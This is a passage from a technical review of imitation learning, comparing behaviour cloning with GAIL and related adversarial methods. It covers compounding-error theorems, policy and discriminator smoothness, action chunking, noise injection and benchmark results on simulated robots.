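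GAIL does not query the expert for labels, so it does not share this guarantee. In Sriraman and colleagues' worst case, two policies in the same environment produce noisy trajectories that are nearly indistinguishable. Knowing the environment does not help to tell the policies apart, so GAIL would still need an enormous number of recordings, even with its trials in the environment. In any case, GAIL is trained to match the recorded behaviour, including the slips.

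They tested the theory by training small language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With a clean expert, BC learned fastest. They then corrupted each of the expert's tokens with probability 0.2, and every token after the first error. BC learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. In the method based on their theory, the learner always takes its most probable action and the expert labels the resulting states. This method reached perfect accuracy.

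In a second experiment, a small student model learned to solve school mathematics problems from a larger teacher model. Even without added noise, the student did much better when it learned from the teacher's responses to the student's own attempts than when it learned by BC. This does not contradict Foster and colleagues' theorem, since the student probably could not represent the teacher's policy.

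### Networks, training and changed environments

None of these theorems directly describes a neural network trained on a few demonstrations. Rajaraman et al. and Xu et al. study tabular policies, where data from one state does not affect the policy in another. Foster et al. allow any kind of policy, but their simplest bound requires a finite set of policies. They extend it to infinite sets by counting how many policies differ appreciably, but this count is hard to obtain for a neural network and may be very large.

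Realisability is also a substantial assumption. A policy that draws its actions from a single bell curve cannot represent an expert who passes an obstacle on both sides. Foster and colleagues have a version of their theorem for experts outside the policy class. In that version, BC's guarantee again includes a factor of H if they measure the mismatch between expert and class as an average error per step, but not if they measure it on whole trajectories.

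The theorems allow for only limited optimisation error. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, a training loss ε above the minimum per trajectory adds about Rε to the gap. If a network's loss is just 0.001 above the minimum per step, the excess over a 1,000-step trajectory is 1, which makes the guarantee useless.

For TV-AIL in tasks with no way back, an error of ε in the total distance adds about 8ε/c to the gap. Here c is the smallest probability, under the learned policy, of getting from one good state to another between any two times. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ε/c was 0.44 for 1,000 steps, so the extra term was about 3.5. It stayed nearly constant as episodes grew longer. Those tests used gradient-based training on a table with 20 states, so they do not guarantee that GAIL's two networks will find an equally good solution.

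All of these bounds also assume that the test environment is the one in which the expert was recorded. In the two-step example, TV-AIL learned what to do in s₂ from where the actions led. Suppose that, after training, the two actions swap their effects and rewards in s₂ at the first step. TV-AIL then makes a fatal mistake in every episode that starts in s₂, and its gap rises from 0 to 1. BC still guesses, so its gap remains 0.5.

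## Smoothness of the policy and of the discriminator in continuous control

Most theorems on lost return count the steps on which the clone takes a wrong action, but with a continuous action such as a steering angle, the clone is nearly always slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give the example of estimating a curve of limited steepness from n exact samples. The learner can reduce its error to about 1/n, but in the worst case it has no chance of predicting a new value exactly. The return then depends on whether small action errors die away or grow, which depends on how the policy responds to small changes in the state.

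### Lipschitz constants and feedback

A *Lipschitz constant* puts a number on smoothness. A function f has the Lipschitz constant L if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y| for all x and y,

so its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. A policy that steers back by half the car's distance from the lane centre has L = 0.5. A policy that switches from full left to full right at the centre line has no finite Lipschitz constant.

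Let x be the car's distance from the centre in centimetres, and let a steering command u move the car sideways by u centimetres in one step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ.

With the policy u = −kx, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − k. This is a *closed loop*, because the policy's output changes its next input. The loop is stable, meaning that deviations shrink, if k is between 0 and 2. The table shows how a deviation of 10 cm changes under an expert with k = 0.5 and under a clone with k = −0.2, which steers slightly away from the centre.

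| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (factor 0.5) | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Clone (factor 1.2) | 10 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 29.9 | 35.8 | 43.0 | 51.6 | 61.9 |

Repeated errors behave in the same way. If every command is 1 cm too far to the right, a car that starts in the centre settles 2 cm off centre under the expert's policy, but under the clone's policy it is 26 cm off centre after ten steps and still moving away.

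The failing clone is smoother than the expert, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 instead of 0.5. A policy with k = 2.2 is much less smooth and also fails, because it overcorrects and the car swings from side to side in growing arcs. A low Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't ensure that the car stays on the road. The correction needs the right direction and roughly the right strength, and the recordings may contain little information about either. For example, if the expert never strays more than 1 cm from the centre, the clone's commands in the recorded states differ from the expert's by at most 0.7 cm.

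### Smooth clones with exponential error growth

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially even in a stable environment. They assume that deviations shrink exponentially both when the expert is in control and when a fixed sequence of commands runs without feedback (*open-loop stability*). The expert is deterministic and smooth. The learner has n recordings of the expert, but it doesn't know how the environment works and can't practise in it.

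The theorem covers policies that choose an action from the current state alone, with a mean action whose Lipschitz constant is at most L and whose curvature is at most M. Any randomness must be the same in every state. A smooth network trained on squared error fits this description, as does a bell curve of constant width. For some family of tasks, a learner can bring the error on the expert's states down to order ε, but whatever method produced the policy, its error in at least one of the tasks is at least of order

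min(1.05^H ε, 1/(ML²)).

The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The upper bound falls as L and M rise, so the theorem allows for less smooth policies to do better.

The proof uses two environments, each with its own expert, that look identical in the recordings. There, the first of the two state variables is zero wherever the environments could otherwise be told apart. In one environment, deviations in the first variable would grow on their own, but the second variable pulls the first back. The expert's response to the second variable, which the recordings show, cancels this pull. The expert compensates by correcting the first variable directly, but the recordings don't show this correction.

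Suppose the clone copies the cancellation and responds to the first variable with a times its value. For one setting of the construction, each step then multiplies a deviation by 1.4 + a in the first environment and by −0.9 + a in the second. The first is stable only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and the second only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilises both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes deviations grow by 15% per step in either environment, or a thousandfold in 50 steps. The initial deviation comes from other episodes, which start in a region where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can estimate only to within about ε.

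Doing nothing would keep both environments stable, though it would not imitate the expert. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a construction of this kind, random commands eventually did better than every learned policy. The BC policy's error in the environment also rose during training while its loss on held-out data fell.

If the environment may be unstable without feedback, every method that learns from recordings alone has an error of at least order min(2^H ε, 1) on some task, whatever kind of policy it learns, provided the state has enough variables (the required number grows with the logarithm of H). BC avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilises the environment and the expert's states are spread out smoothly enough for the recordings to contain small deviations in all directions.

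These bounds apply to adversarial methods only when they learn without trials. GAIL's trials could reveal which of the two environments it is in, because an unstable policy soon reaches states that the expert never visits. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner that knew the environment could restrict itself to policies that stabilise it. They leave open the benefits and limits of online trials, so it is plausible but unproved that GAIL avoids the bounds.

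### Policies that escape the lower bound

A simpler task shows what kinds of policy can avoid the problem. The state is a single number with

xₜ₊₁ = ξρxₜ + uₜ,

where the learner knows ρ, which is above 1, but not the sign ξ, which is either +1 or −1. A smooth fixed policy behaves like u = kx near zero, so deviations grow for at least one of the signs. With ρ = 1.1, the best choice is k = 0, and they grow by 10% per step. Simchowitz and colleagues describe several policies that do better:

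- The policy alternates between u = −ρx and u = ρx. One of these cancels the deviation completely, and the other at most multiplies it by 2.2 first.
- The policy works out the sign from the first transition and then always cancels the deviation.
- The policy picks ρx or −ρx at random in each step. After ten steps the deviation is zero with probability 1023/1024, but in the remaining case 1 cm has grown to 27 metres.
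- The policy switches between ρx and −ρx according to the size of x, in bands that become ever narrower near zero. It is deterministic but far from smooth.

The random policy is relevant to comparing action distributions because its mean action is zero everywhere while its spread grows with distance from the centre. A bell curve of constant width cannot reproduce that growing spread. In this example, a policy that is uncertain in unfamiliar states controls the car better than a confident smooth one, but on rare occasions it fails disastrously. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound for a broad class of such policies.

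In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary BC, and better still when it executed four or eight predicted actions in a row. The expert had only one way of acting, so the advantage did not come from representing several modes.

### Training noise that the loss hides

A small change to a network's weights can move a closed loop from stable to unstable. In the lane-keeping example, lowering k from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the command at a deviation of 10 cm by only 0.2 cm. Over 1,000 steps, however, the deviation shrinks to almost nothing with k = 0.01 and would grow to 2 km with k = −0.01.

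Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found such sensitivity in simulated walking tasks. They made cloning as easy as they could, with 1,000 expert trajectories of 1,000 steps, a deterministic expert, and a learner network that could represent the expert's policy. On a two-legged walker, BC's loss on held-out data fell steadily, but the return fluctuated sharply, even between consecutive weight updates.

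The swings come from the random choice of training examples in each update. They persisted when Block and colleagues supplied fresh expert trajectories at every update, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation. Larger networks and standard regularisation did not remove them. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate helped but made training slower or more expensive. The best remedy was to keep a running average of the weights,

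θ_avg ← (1 − γ) θ_avg + γ θ,

and to use the averaged network as the policy. This reduced the swings in every setting they tried and never hurt performance.

They also prove that the mismatch can be exponential. In their constructed task, policies whose difference from the expert has a Lipschitz constant of at most δ have a BC loss of at most order Hδ², but the worst of them loses return of at least order H(e^(cHδ) − 1) for some constant c. The walker results are empirical, and the size of the swings varied between tasks, with milder swings for a simulated humanoid. The swings were larger with smaller datasets, so the score of a single network cloned from few demonstrations depends partly on when training happened to stop.

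### Predicting several actions at once

In *action chunking*, the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one state and executes several of them before it receives another state. This reduces the feedback that makes errors grow. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking reduces this error growth in open-loop stable environments.

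Suppose the lane now slopes gently towards its centre, so that deviations shrink by 10% per step without steering. A clone wrongly steers outwards by 0.2 times the deviation, which makes the closed-loop factor 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. But the clone predicts each chunk of commands as if the deviation will shrink by a fifth at each step, so a chunk that starts at deviation x contains the commands 0.2x, 0.16x, 0.128x and so on. After a chunk of ℓ commands, the deviation is (3 × 0.9^ℓ − 2 × 0.8^ℓ) times its starting value.

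| Commands executed before the next look | Deviation after 16 steps, from 10 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46 cm |
| 4 | 17 cm |
| 8 | 9 cm |
| 16 | 5 cm |

The clone's implied model of the environment is wrong throughout. Long chunks still help because the environment removes more of the existing deviation than the shrinking commands add. Zhang and colleagues show that if the predicted behaviour is stable in the implied model and the chunk is long enough, the squared trajectory error is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data. This constant does not grow with episode length, and the required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the stability.

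In their experiments on a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, with 100 expert trajectories, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. Predicting long sequences but executing only one action at a time did not give the same benefit. A low-level controller moves this arm to the commanded positions, which makes the system that the policy controls open-loop stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without this property, chunking severely reduced performance.

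### Disturbing the expert and adding local controllers

For environments that are unstable without feedback, Zhang and colleagues recommend *noise injection* while recording the expert. The system adds a random disturbance to each command before carrying it out but records the command the expert intended. If a disturbance pushes the car 10 cm off centre, the recording then contains the expert's 5 cm correction, which shows that k is 0.5. Disturbances grow most in the directions where errors would compound fastest, so the recordings contain the most evidence about how the expert corrects errors in those directions.

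Zhang and colleagues prove that if half the trajectories are undisturbed and the expert, the clone and the environment are all smooth, the squared trajectory error grows at most in proportion to the episode length times the squared training error. Here a smooth policy is part of what makes the proof work, alongside data that show the right correction. On HalfCheetah, injecting enough noise raised performance to about the level of DAgger, which needs repeated rounds with the expert. Recording the disturbed commands as if the expert had intended them was catastrophic at high noise levels. (Posterior BC does add noise to recorded actions, but in order to widen the action distribution.)

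Choosing the size of the disturbance normally takes trial and error. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) estimates it by comparing a diffusion policy's sampled actions with the expert's recorded ones. The method then generates disturbed states and corrective actions around the recordings without further input from the expert. In simulations of an arm reaching for a lever in a cluttered engine room, it matched the best noise level found in hindsight. An overconfident policy that had memorised the recordings would show too little error on them, so the calibration depends on the spread of the policy's sampled actions being informative.

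Another approach builds the correction into the policy's output. In Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, the clone predicts short sequences of local controllers, each combining a planned command with a rule for steering back to the planned path. Training adds noise to the recorded states, and the policy adds the same kind of noise when it runs. On a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, one demonstration with these additions gave better results than ten without them, though results varied widely between training runs. The controllers must be designed by hand or calculated from a simulator, so this method requires knowledge that ordinary BC does not use.

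Smoothing the policy without such knowledge can also help. Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, point out that BC allows the policy's actions to change arbitrarily steeply between recorded states. Their policy looks up the nearest recorded states, predicts an action from each one and its difference from the current state, and combines the predictions. It performed 15–46% better than BC across simulated control and manipulation tasks. Pfeifer and colleagues also argue that smoothing slows the growth of errors, but their bound multiplies the deviation by the environment's Lipschitz constant at every step. If this constant is above 1, the bound still grows exponentially, so their measured improvements are stronger evidence for smoothing than this part of the theory.

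### Sharp discriminators and the gradient penalty

With few demonstrations, a discriminator that peaks narrowly around each recorded pair can leave the policy without a useful reward, even if it does not isolate the pairs exactly. Suppose the recorded steering angle is 0° and the policy currently steers at 5°. Let the discriminator be D = 0.9 exp(−a²/(2w²)), where a is the steering angle and w is the width of the peak. With w = 0.5°, the reward −log(1 − D) is effectively zero at both 5° and 4°, so the policy gets no indication that 4° is better. With w = 5°, the reward rises from 0.79 at 5° to 1.06 at 4°, so the policy can improve gradually.

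*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, by Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, studies this problem in a version of GAIL that reuses data from old trials. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the total future reward of each action, and training moves a deterministic policy along the critic's slope towards actions with higher estimates. Peaks in the discriminator's reward make the critic hard to train, and the reward also keeps changing as the discriminator learns.

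Variation in the reward can also accumulate over time. In the lane-keeping example, suppose the reward changes by at most 1 per centimetre and γ is 0.99. Under the expert's policy, the total discounted reward changes by at most about 2 per centimetre of initial deviation. Under the clone with the factor 1.2, this bound reaches 24 after ten steps and keeps growing. Blondé and colleagues call this *compounding variations*.

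Their remedy is the *gradient penalty*, which researchers first developed for image generators. The discriminator minimises its usual loss plus a term for steepness:

−E[log D] over expert pairs − E[log(1 − D)] over the policy's pairs + λ E[(‖∇D(s, a)‖ − k)²].

Here ‖∇D‖ is the steepness of D with respect to the state and action together, k is the target steepness, and λ is the weight of the penalty (a different λ from that of the entropy bonus). With λ = 10 and k = 1, the penalty is 40 at a steepness of 3 and zero at a steepness of 1. It is 6.4 at a steepness of 0.2, so a positive k also discourages a discriminator that is too flat. The last average is over sampled pairs, so the penalty limits steepness near those samples but not everywhere.

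In Blondé and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, leaving the discriminator's steepness unconstrained gave the worst results. They describe constraining it as necessary for their method to learn anything on their modest hardware. The explicit gradient penalty did better than the other regularisers. How consistently a discriminator satisfied the constraint strongly predicted the policy's return. Rescaling the returns to cope with the changing reward did not help, and on two tasks it made performance significantly worse.

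A later experiment by other researchers, who trained more than 500,000 agents, qualified this result. According to Blondé and colleagues, methods that directly limit the discriminator's steepness were always among the best. But general-purpose regularisers, such as penalising large weights or randomly switching off parts of the network during training, could often match them. Blondé and colleagues respond that these regularisers also indirectly make the discriminator smoother. Both sets of results indicate that the discriminator needs some regularisation, but they don't establish whether regularisation works because it makes the discriminator smoother.

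### Does a smooth discriminator give a smooth policy?

A smooth discriminator does not guarantee a smooth policy, even in a task with only one step. Let x be the car's position relative to an obstacle and let a be the steering command, both between −1 and 1, and suppose the reward is 1 + xa. The corresponding discriminator, D = 1 − e^(−(1 + xa)), has a slope of at most 1.42. Yet the policy that maximises the reward jumps at x = 0, from a = −1 when x is negative to a = +1 when x is positive.

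GAIL's entropy bonus softens the jump, but only slightly at the weight of 0.001 that Ho and Ermon used. If the only choices are −1 and +1, the optimal probability of +1 rises from 0.12 to 0.88 as x moves from −0.001 to 0.001. Further training rounds may remove the jump if the expert steers more gently, because D then decreases for the extreme commands, but this smoothness comes from the expert's example. The policy network may also be unable to represent a sudden jump.

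Blondé and colleagues' theorems concern the smoothness of the estimated future reward and assume that the environment and the policy are smooth, so they do not prove that penalising the discriminator's gradient makes the policy smooth. Their experiments are good evidence that a gradient penalty improves the return of this kind of adversarial imitation, but return does not measure a policy's smoothness. Sohm and colleagues' Klask robot combined an extreme policy with a discriminator that was nearly flat in one direction. A direct test would be to train GAIL policies with and without the penalty on the same few demonstrations and compare their actions in pairs of nearby states.

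## Benchmark experiments in the demonstration environment

The claim that GAIL needs fewer demonstrations than BC goes back to experiments on nine simulated control tasks in Ho and Ermon's 2016 paper. Like most later comparisons, these experiments measured return in the same simulator in which the expert had acted. Return shows which policy performs better but gives only indirect evidence about the policies' action distributions.

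### The original comparison

Ho and Ermon trained an expert on each task's true reward and then gave BC and GAIL the same numbers of trajectories, each with about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows the average returns from their appendix, rescaled so that 0% is the return of a random policy and 100% is the expert's. The GAIL figures are for training without an entropy bonus.

| Task | Fewest trajectories | BC | GAIL | Most trajectories | BC | GAIL |
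|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 29% | 100% | 10 | 87% | 100% |
| Acrobot | 1 | 56% | 98% | 10 | 84% | 97% |
| Mountain Car | 1 | 62% | 97% | 10 | 76% | 98% |
| Reacher | 4 | 82% | −61% | 18 | 98% | 89% |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4% | 101% | 25 | 84% | 108% |
| Hopper | 4 | 1% | 101% | 25 | 95% | 100% |
| Walker | 4 | 0% | 73% | 25 | 24% | 102% |
| Ant | 4 | 39% | 76% | 25 | 77% | 98% |
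| Humanoid | 80 | 13% | 107% | 240 | 59% | 108% |

GAIL reached at least 70% in every setting except Reacher with four trajectories. Its advantage over BC was largest on HalfCheetah and Hopper with four trajectories, where BC scored about the same as random actions. On Hopper with 25 trajectories, BC scored almost as well as GAIL.

The result was reversed on Reacher, the simulated reaching arm. With four trajectories, GAIL did worse than a random policy, and the small entropy bonus raised its score only to 28%. A Reacher episode lasts 50 steps, so its trajectories were presumably complete, whereas the walking robots' trajectories had lost most of their steps to thinning. Errors also have less time to compound in 50 steps than in 1,000.

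Ho and Ermon also tested two older methods that practise in the environment but use very simple reward functions. Both balanced the pole perfectly after one demonstration. With four trajectories on Hopper, they reached 100% and 86% of the expert's return. On these two tasks, practice in the environment was enough to beat BC without a neural discriminator. On Ant, a four-legged robot, both did worse than a random policy.

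The BC scores are less reliable than they look. On Walker, BC reached 89% with 11 trajectories but only 19% with 18, and the extra data is unlikely to have caused such a large drop. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven training runs for the three classic tasks and Reacher, but for the other robots they mention only averages over 50 episodes, so a Walker score probably reflects a single trained network. Block and colleagues later found that the return of a cloned walker can swing sharply between consecutive weight updates. Ho and Ermon also held out 30% of BC's pairs to decide when to stop training, which left about 140 of the 200 pairs in four trajectories for training.

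### Comparing states or changing the divergence

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether adversarial methods beat BC because they compare states or because they use a different divergence. They compared BC with two adversarial methods, AIRL and FAIRL. AIRL minimises the reverse KL between occupancy measures. FAIRL, which they created for this test, minimises the forward KL, the same direction as BC.

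The experts were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards spread-out action distributions, and the demonstrations were sampled from those distributions. Each learner received 4, 16 or 32 trajectories, thinned to every twentieth step. Each method was trained three times per setting, and the version with the best result over ten test episodes was scored on 50 episodes. The table gives the average return when the policy takes its most likely action, followed by the average return when it samples its actions.

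| Robot | Trajectories | BC | AIRL (reverse KL) | FAIRL (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −62 / −126 | 8,043 / 7,377 | 7,924 / 7,453 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 872 / 302 | 8,347 / 7,061 | 8,302 / 7,522 |
| Ant | 4 | 82 / 19 | 6,024 / 4,598 | 6,607 / 5,525 |
| Ant | 32 | 147 / 94 | 5,984 / 4,406 | 6,365 / 5,442 |
| Walker | 4 | 1,804 / 1,293 | 3,979 / 3,846 | 4,297 / 4,225 |
| Walker | 32 | 726 / 578 | 4,433 / 4,284 | 4,807 / 4,764 |
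| Hopper | 4 | 1,435 / 764 | 3,393 / 2,561 | 3,379 / 3,061 |
| Hopper | 32 | 2,253 / 1,135 | 3,425 / 2,524 | 3,428 / 3,415 |

FAIRL beat BC by a wide margin on every robot and performed about as well as AIRL, even though it uses the same direction of the KL divergence as BC. The direction therefore doesn't explain BC's failures. The results with 16 trajectories followed the same pattern. Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes mainly from matching the states the expert visits.

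The experiments also included DAgger, which applies BC's loss to the states the learner visits. It scored 3,460 on Hopper and 8,418 on HalfCheetah, close to the scores of the adversarial methods with 32 trajectories. This supports the paper's conclusion, although DAgger had far more expert data. It was trained on 1.6 million labels from 200 rounds of 8,000 steps, whereas 32 thinned trajectories contain roughly 1,600 pairs.

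More support comes from *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), a study of more than 500,000 agents. Performance was almost as good when the discriminator compared only states, not actions. Such a discriminator influences the policy's actions only through the states they lead to. High return in these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an adversarial policy has learned the expert's action probabilities.

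Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiment does not separate the effect of comparing states from the effect of practising in the environment, because FAIRL needs practice to compare states. Their BC baseline may also have been weak. With 32 trajectories on HalfCheetah, it earned about a tenth of DAgger's return, whereas Ho and Ermon's clone earned 84% of the expert's return with 25. The experts and networks differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. But Ghasemipour and colleagues' clone learned the mean and width of its bell curve through the same hidden layers, and Li and colleagues found that clones of this design performed very poorly. The loss divides each squared error by σ², the square of the predicted width, so an error counts 100 times as much where the width is 0.05 as where it is 0.5. Training can therefore concentrate on states where the network is overconfident, at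 the expense of the rest.

Orsini and colleagues found that FAIRL performed much worse than the alternatives. Its reward is −h e^h, where h = log D − log(1 − D), and this becomes extremely negative as the discriminator's output D approaches 1. At D = 0.993, h is about 5 and the reward is about −742. Ghasemipour and colleagues limited h to between −10 and 10 and tuned two settings separately for each robot and dataset size. FAIRL's fragility doesn't undermine Ghasemipour and colleagues' argument about the KL direction, which only requires that some forward-KL method can do well.

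### What the gap between likely and sampled actions reveals

On Hopper with four trajectories, sampling actions instead of taking the most likely ones cut BC's return by 47%, AIRL's by 25% and FAIRL's by 9%. If the BC policy's action distribution had been extremely narrow in the states it reached, its samples would have been almost identical to its most likely actions, and the two returns would probably have been close. The distribution was evidently wide enough for sampling to disrupt the policy's gait. This counts against the simple view that BC always produces near-certain policies and adversarial training produces broad ones.

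The amount of return lost is still a poor measure of how spread out a policy's action distributions are. A small error that a stable robot would recover from may make a barely upright one fall. Sampling actions also takes the robot to different states, where its action distributions may be wider or narrower. A clone with less entropy than an AIRL policy could therefore easily lose more return.

The gap also does not show whether either policy is calibrated. The expert sampled its actions when it produced the demonstrations, so a perfectly calibrated learner would have some spread too. One would have to compare BC's spread with the expert's to tell whether it was too large or too small.

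Part of the adversarial policies' spread comes from the entropy bonus in SAC, the algorithm Ghasemipour and colleagues used to train them. They tried multiplying AIRL's reward by 2 to 16 and FAIRL's by 64 to 256. A larger multiplier makes the entropy bonus relatively weaker, although the two rewards also differ in size before scaling. A weaker bonus could explain why FAIRL lost so little from sampling, even though researchers associate its divergence with broad coverage.

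### Thinned and complete demonstrations

Li and colleagues trained BC on one complete trajectory in simulated locomotion tasks and obtained nearly the expert's return. They used a deterministic policy and weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. BC had previously performed poorly with a similar amount of data. Ho and Ermon's 18 thinned trajectories contain about 900 state-action pairs, almost as many as one complete episode of 1,000 steps, but their cloned policies reached only 54% of the expert's return on Hopper and 19% on Walker.

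The explanation lies in the simulators, whose transitions are almost deterministic and whose episodes begin in a small range of states. For finite tasks with deterministic transitions, Li and colleagues cite a bound on BC's gap of order

min(H, SH/N)

instead of the general SH²/N. The clone can retrace a recording, so only an unrecorded starting state costs it anything. Randomness in the environment would remove this protection.

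Without weight decay, Li and colleagues' clones often did well early in training and then declined as it continued, because they chose worse actions in states between the recorded ones. These policies output a single action and no probabilities, so a shrinking action distribution cannot have caused the decline. Overfitting can therefore ruin a clone's return without overconfident probabilities.

Regularisation also explained why ValueDice, a 2020 adversarial method that can learn from recordings alone, had beaten BC with one complete trajectory in its original evaluation. Li and colleagues reproduced that result, but found that ValueDice did poorly without its built-in regulariser and that BC with weight decay matched the regularised version. Allowing ValueDice to interact with the environment made little difference. On ten thinned trajectories it failed even with interaction, while DAC,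 an adversarial method that reuses data from its earlier trials, still worked.

Researchers disagree about whether thinning makes a sensible benchmark. Orsini and colleagues followed the custom because it makes the tasks harder. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, also followed it, but they see little practical justification for discarding data that the designer already has. One argument for thinning is that a real car never retraces a recorded drive exactly, so testing BC with a complete recording in a deterministic simulator overstates its performance. Li and colleagues recommend benchmarks with random transitions and varied starting states, which would test recovery from unfamiliar states without deleting any data.

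Arulkumaran and Lillrank's results show that subsampling the demonstrations doesn't by itself make BC fail. They kept every twentieth transition from datasets of a million, which left about 50,000 per robot. They gave each method the same tuning budget and trained it five times.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
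| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| Average return in the dataset | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |

BC clearly beat GAIL on three robots, and the small difference on Walker2D is well within the variation between training runs. On Hopper, BC took 18 seconds, while a million steps of GAIL training took 44 minutes. The experiments did not test learning from few demonstrations, and the expert was an agent that had not finished training. The reinforcement learning algorithm was also a limitation, since even with the true reward it reached only 536 on Walker2D, half the dataset's average.

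GMMIL, which did best overall, compares occupancy measures without training a classifier. It rewards a state-action pair for resembling the expert's pairs and penalises it for resembling the learner's own, using a fixed formula for similarity. Since GMMIL outperformed GAIL on all four robots, GAIL's problems here probably came from adversarial training rather than from trying to match the expert's behaviour. However, GMMIL used more than 14 gigabytes of memory on Hopper, compared with about 0.6 for GAIL.

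### Human demonstrations

Most of these experts were trained programs, but Orsini and colleagues also used recordings of people controlling a simulated five-fingered hand to open a door or hammer a nail. They gave every learner 11 trajectories, again keeping only every twentieth pair, and compared the results with those from synthetic demonstrations of the same two tasks.

The best discriminators for human demonstrations were smaller, learned more slowly and needed more regularisation than those for synthetic ones, which suggests that a discriminator can easily overfit to a person's habits. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), worked best with human demonstrations, while AIRL's, log D − log(1 − D), worked best with synthetic ones. On the door task, the discriminator did better without the human's actions as input.

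Orsini and colleagues suspect that the length of the recordings is partly responsible. The human operators decided when they had finished, but every learner's episode lasted exactly 200 steps. The learners may therefore have been unable to match the human's occupancy measure. The Jensen-Shannon divergence puts a finite limit on the penalty for any mismatch, which may explain why GAIL's reward worked better. Some of the hammer recordings also had low returns and were probably failed attempts.

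Human behaviour raises a further problem for comparing action distributions. People sometimes pause to think before they act, so the most common action in a given state may be to do nothing. Suppose the demonstrator stays still with probability 0.95 and reaches for the handle with probability 0.05. A perfectly calibrated clone will start to move after 20 steps on average if it samples its actions, but will never move if it always takes the most likely one. Many benchmarks evaluate policies by their most likely action, which can make a calibrated clone look broken.

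Orsini and colleagues used BC only to pretrain adversarial policies, so their study does not establish which method learns better from people. Two tasks are also too few for general conclusions. Pretraining helped little, although Ho and Ermon had expected it to speed up GAIL considerably. The cloned policy usually deteriorated soon after adversarial training began because the discriminator and the critic still had random weights.

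### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

A robot can learn to stay upright from GAIL's reward even if the discriminator has learned nothing. If the discriminator's output D is fixed at 0.5, the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.693 per step, so a robot that walks for 1,000 steps collects 693 and one that falls after 100 steps collects 69. With the reward log D, the totals are −693 and −69, so the robot gets a higher total by falling early.

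In five of Orsini and colleagues' ten tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls or drops an object. On these tasks, GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), did much better than the other rewards. Orsini and colleagues then corrected for episode length by treating a finished episode as if it continued in a special *absorbing state*, which the discriminator classifies like any other state, and the advantage disappeared. They conclude that the reward's bias towards long episodes had driven much of the learning.

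This casts doubt on part of Ho and Ermon's evidence. Their GAIL used the same reward, and in Cartpole, Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid a longer episode generally means a higher return. But the bias can't explain the HalfCheetah result, because episodes there have a fixed length, and GAIL matched the expert with four trajectories while BC did worse than random. In Mountain Car and Acrobot, the aim is to finish quickly, so the bias works against GAIL, which still reached 97% and 98% with one trajectory.

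### Overfitted discriminators and unstable training

With few demonstrations, the discriminator can memorise the expert's pairs, after which its reward no longer guides the policy towards them. Orsini and colleagues found that a discriminator without internal regularisation worked best with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. This low rate was enough for excellent results on the four easier walking robots, but the humanoid and the robot hand needed explicit regularisation.

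These results show GAIL at its best. For each design choice, Orsini and colleagues report roughly the score a user could expect from the best of 13 randomly chosen configurations. Picking the best one requires the true reward, which someone with only demonstrations doesn't have. The configuration can affect performance a great deal. How they rescaled the network's inputs often mattered more than the reward function or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and the best method of rescaling differed between tasks.

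Another approach is to add synthetic demonstrations to the expert dataset. *SD2AIL* (2025) generates them with a diffusion model for adversarial imitation learning, and replays the most valuable real and synthetic examples more often. The extra examples may make it harder for the discriminator to memorise individual pairs. But if the diffusion model learns about the expert only from the original recordings, its output adds no evidence about what the expert would do in situations they don't cover.

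Training can also fail. In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) repeated GAIL training 11 times on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, using three versions with deterministic policies and two with stochastic policies. The deterministic versions diverged in more than 36% of runs. The stochastic versions always converged, but took about ten times as long and tended to reach lower returns than the best deterministic runs.

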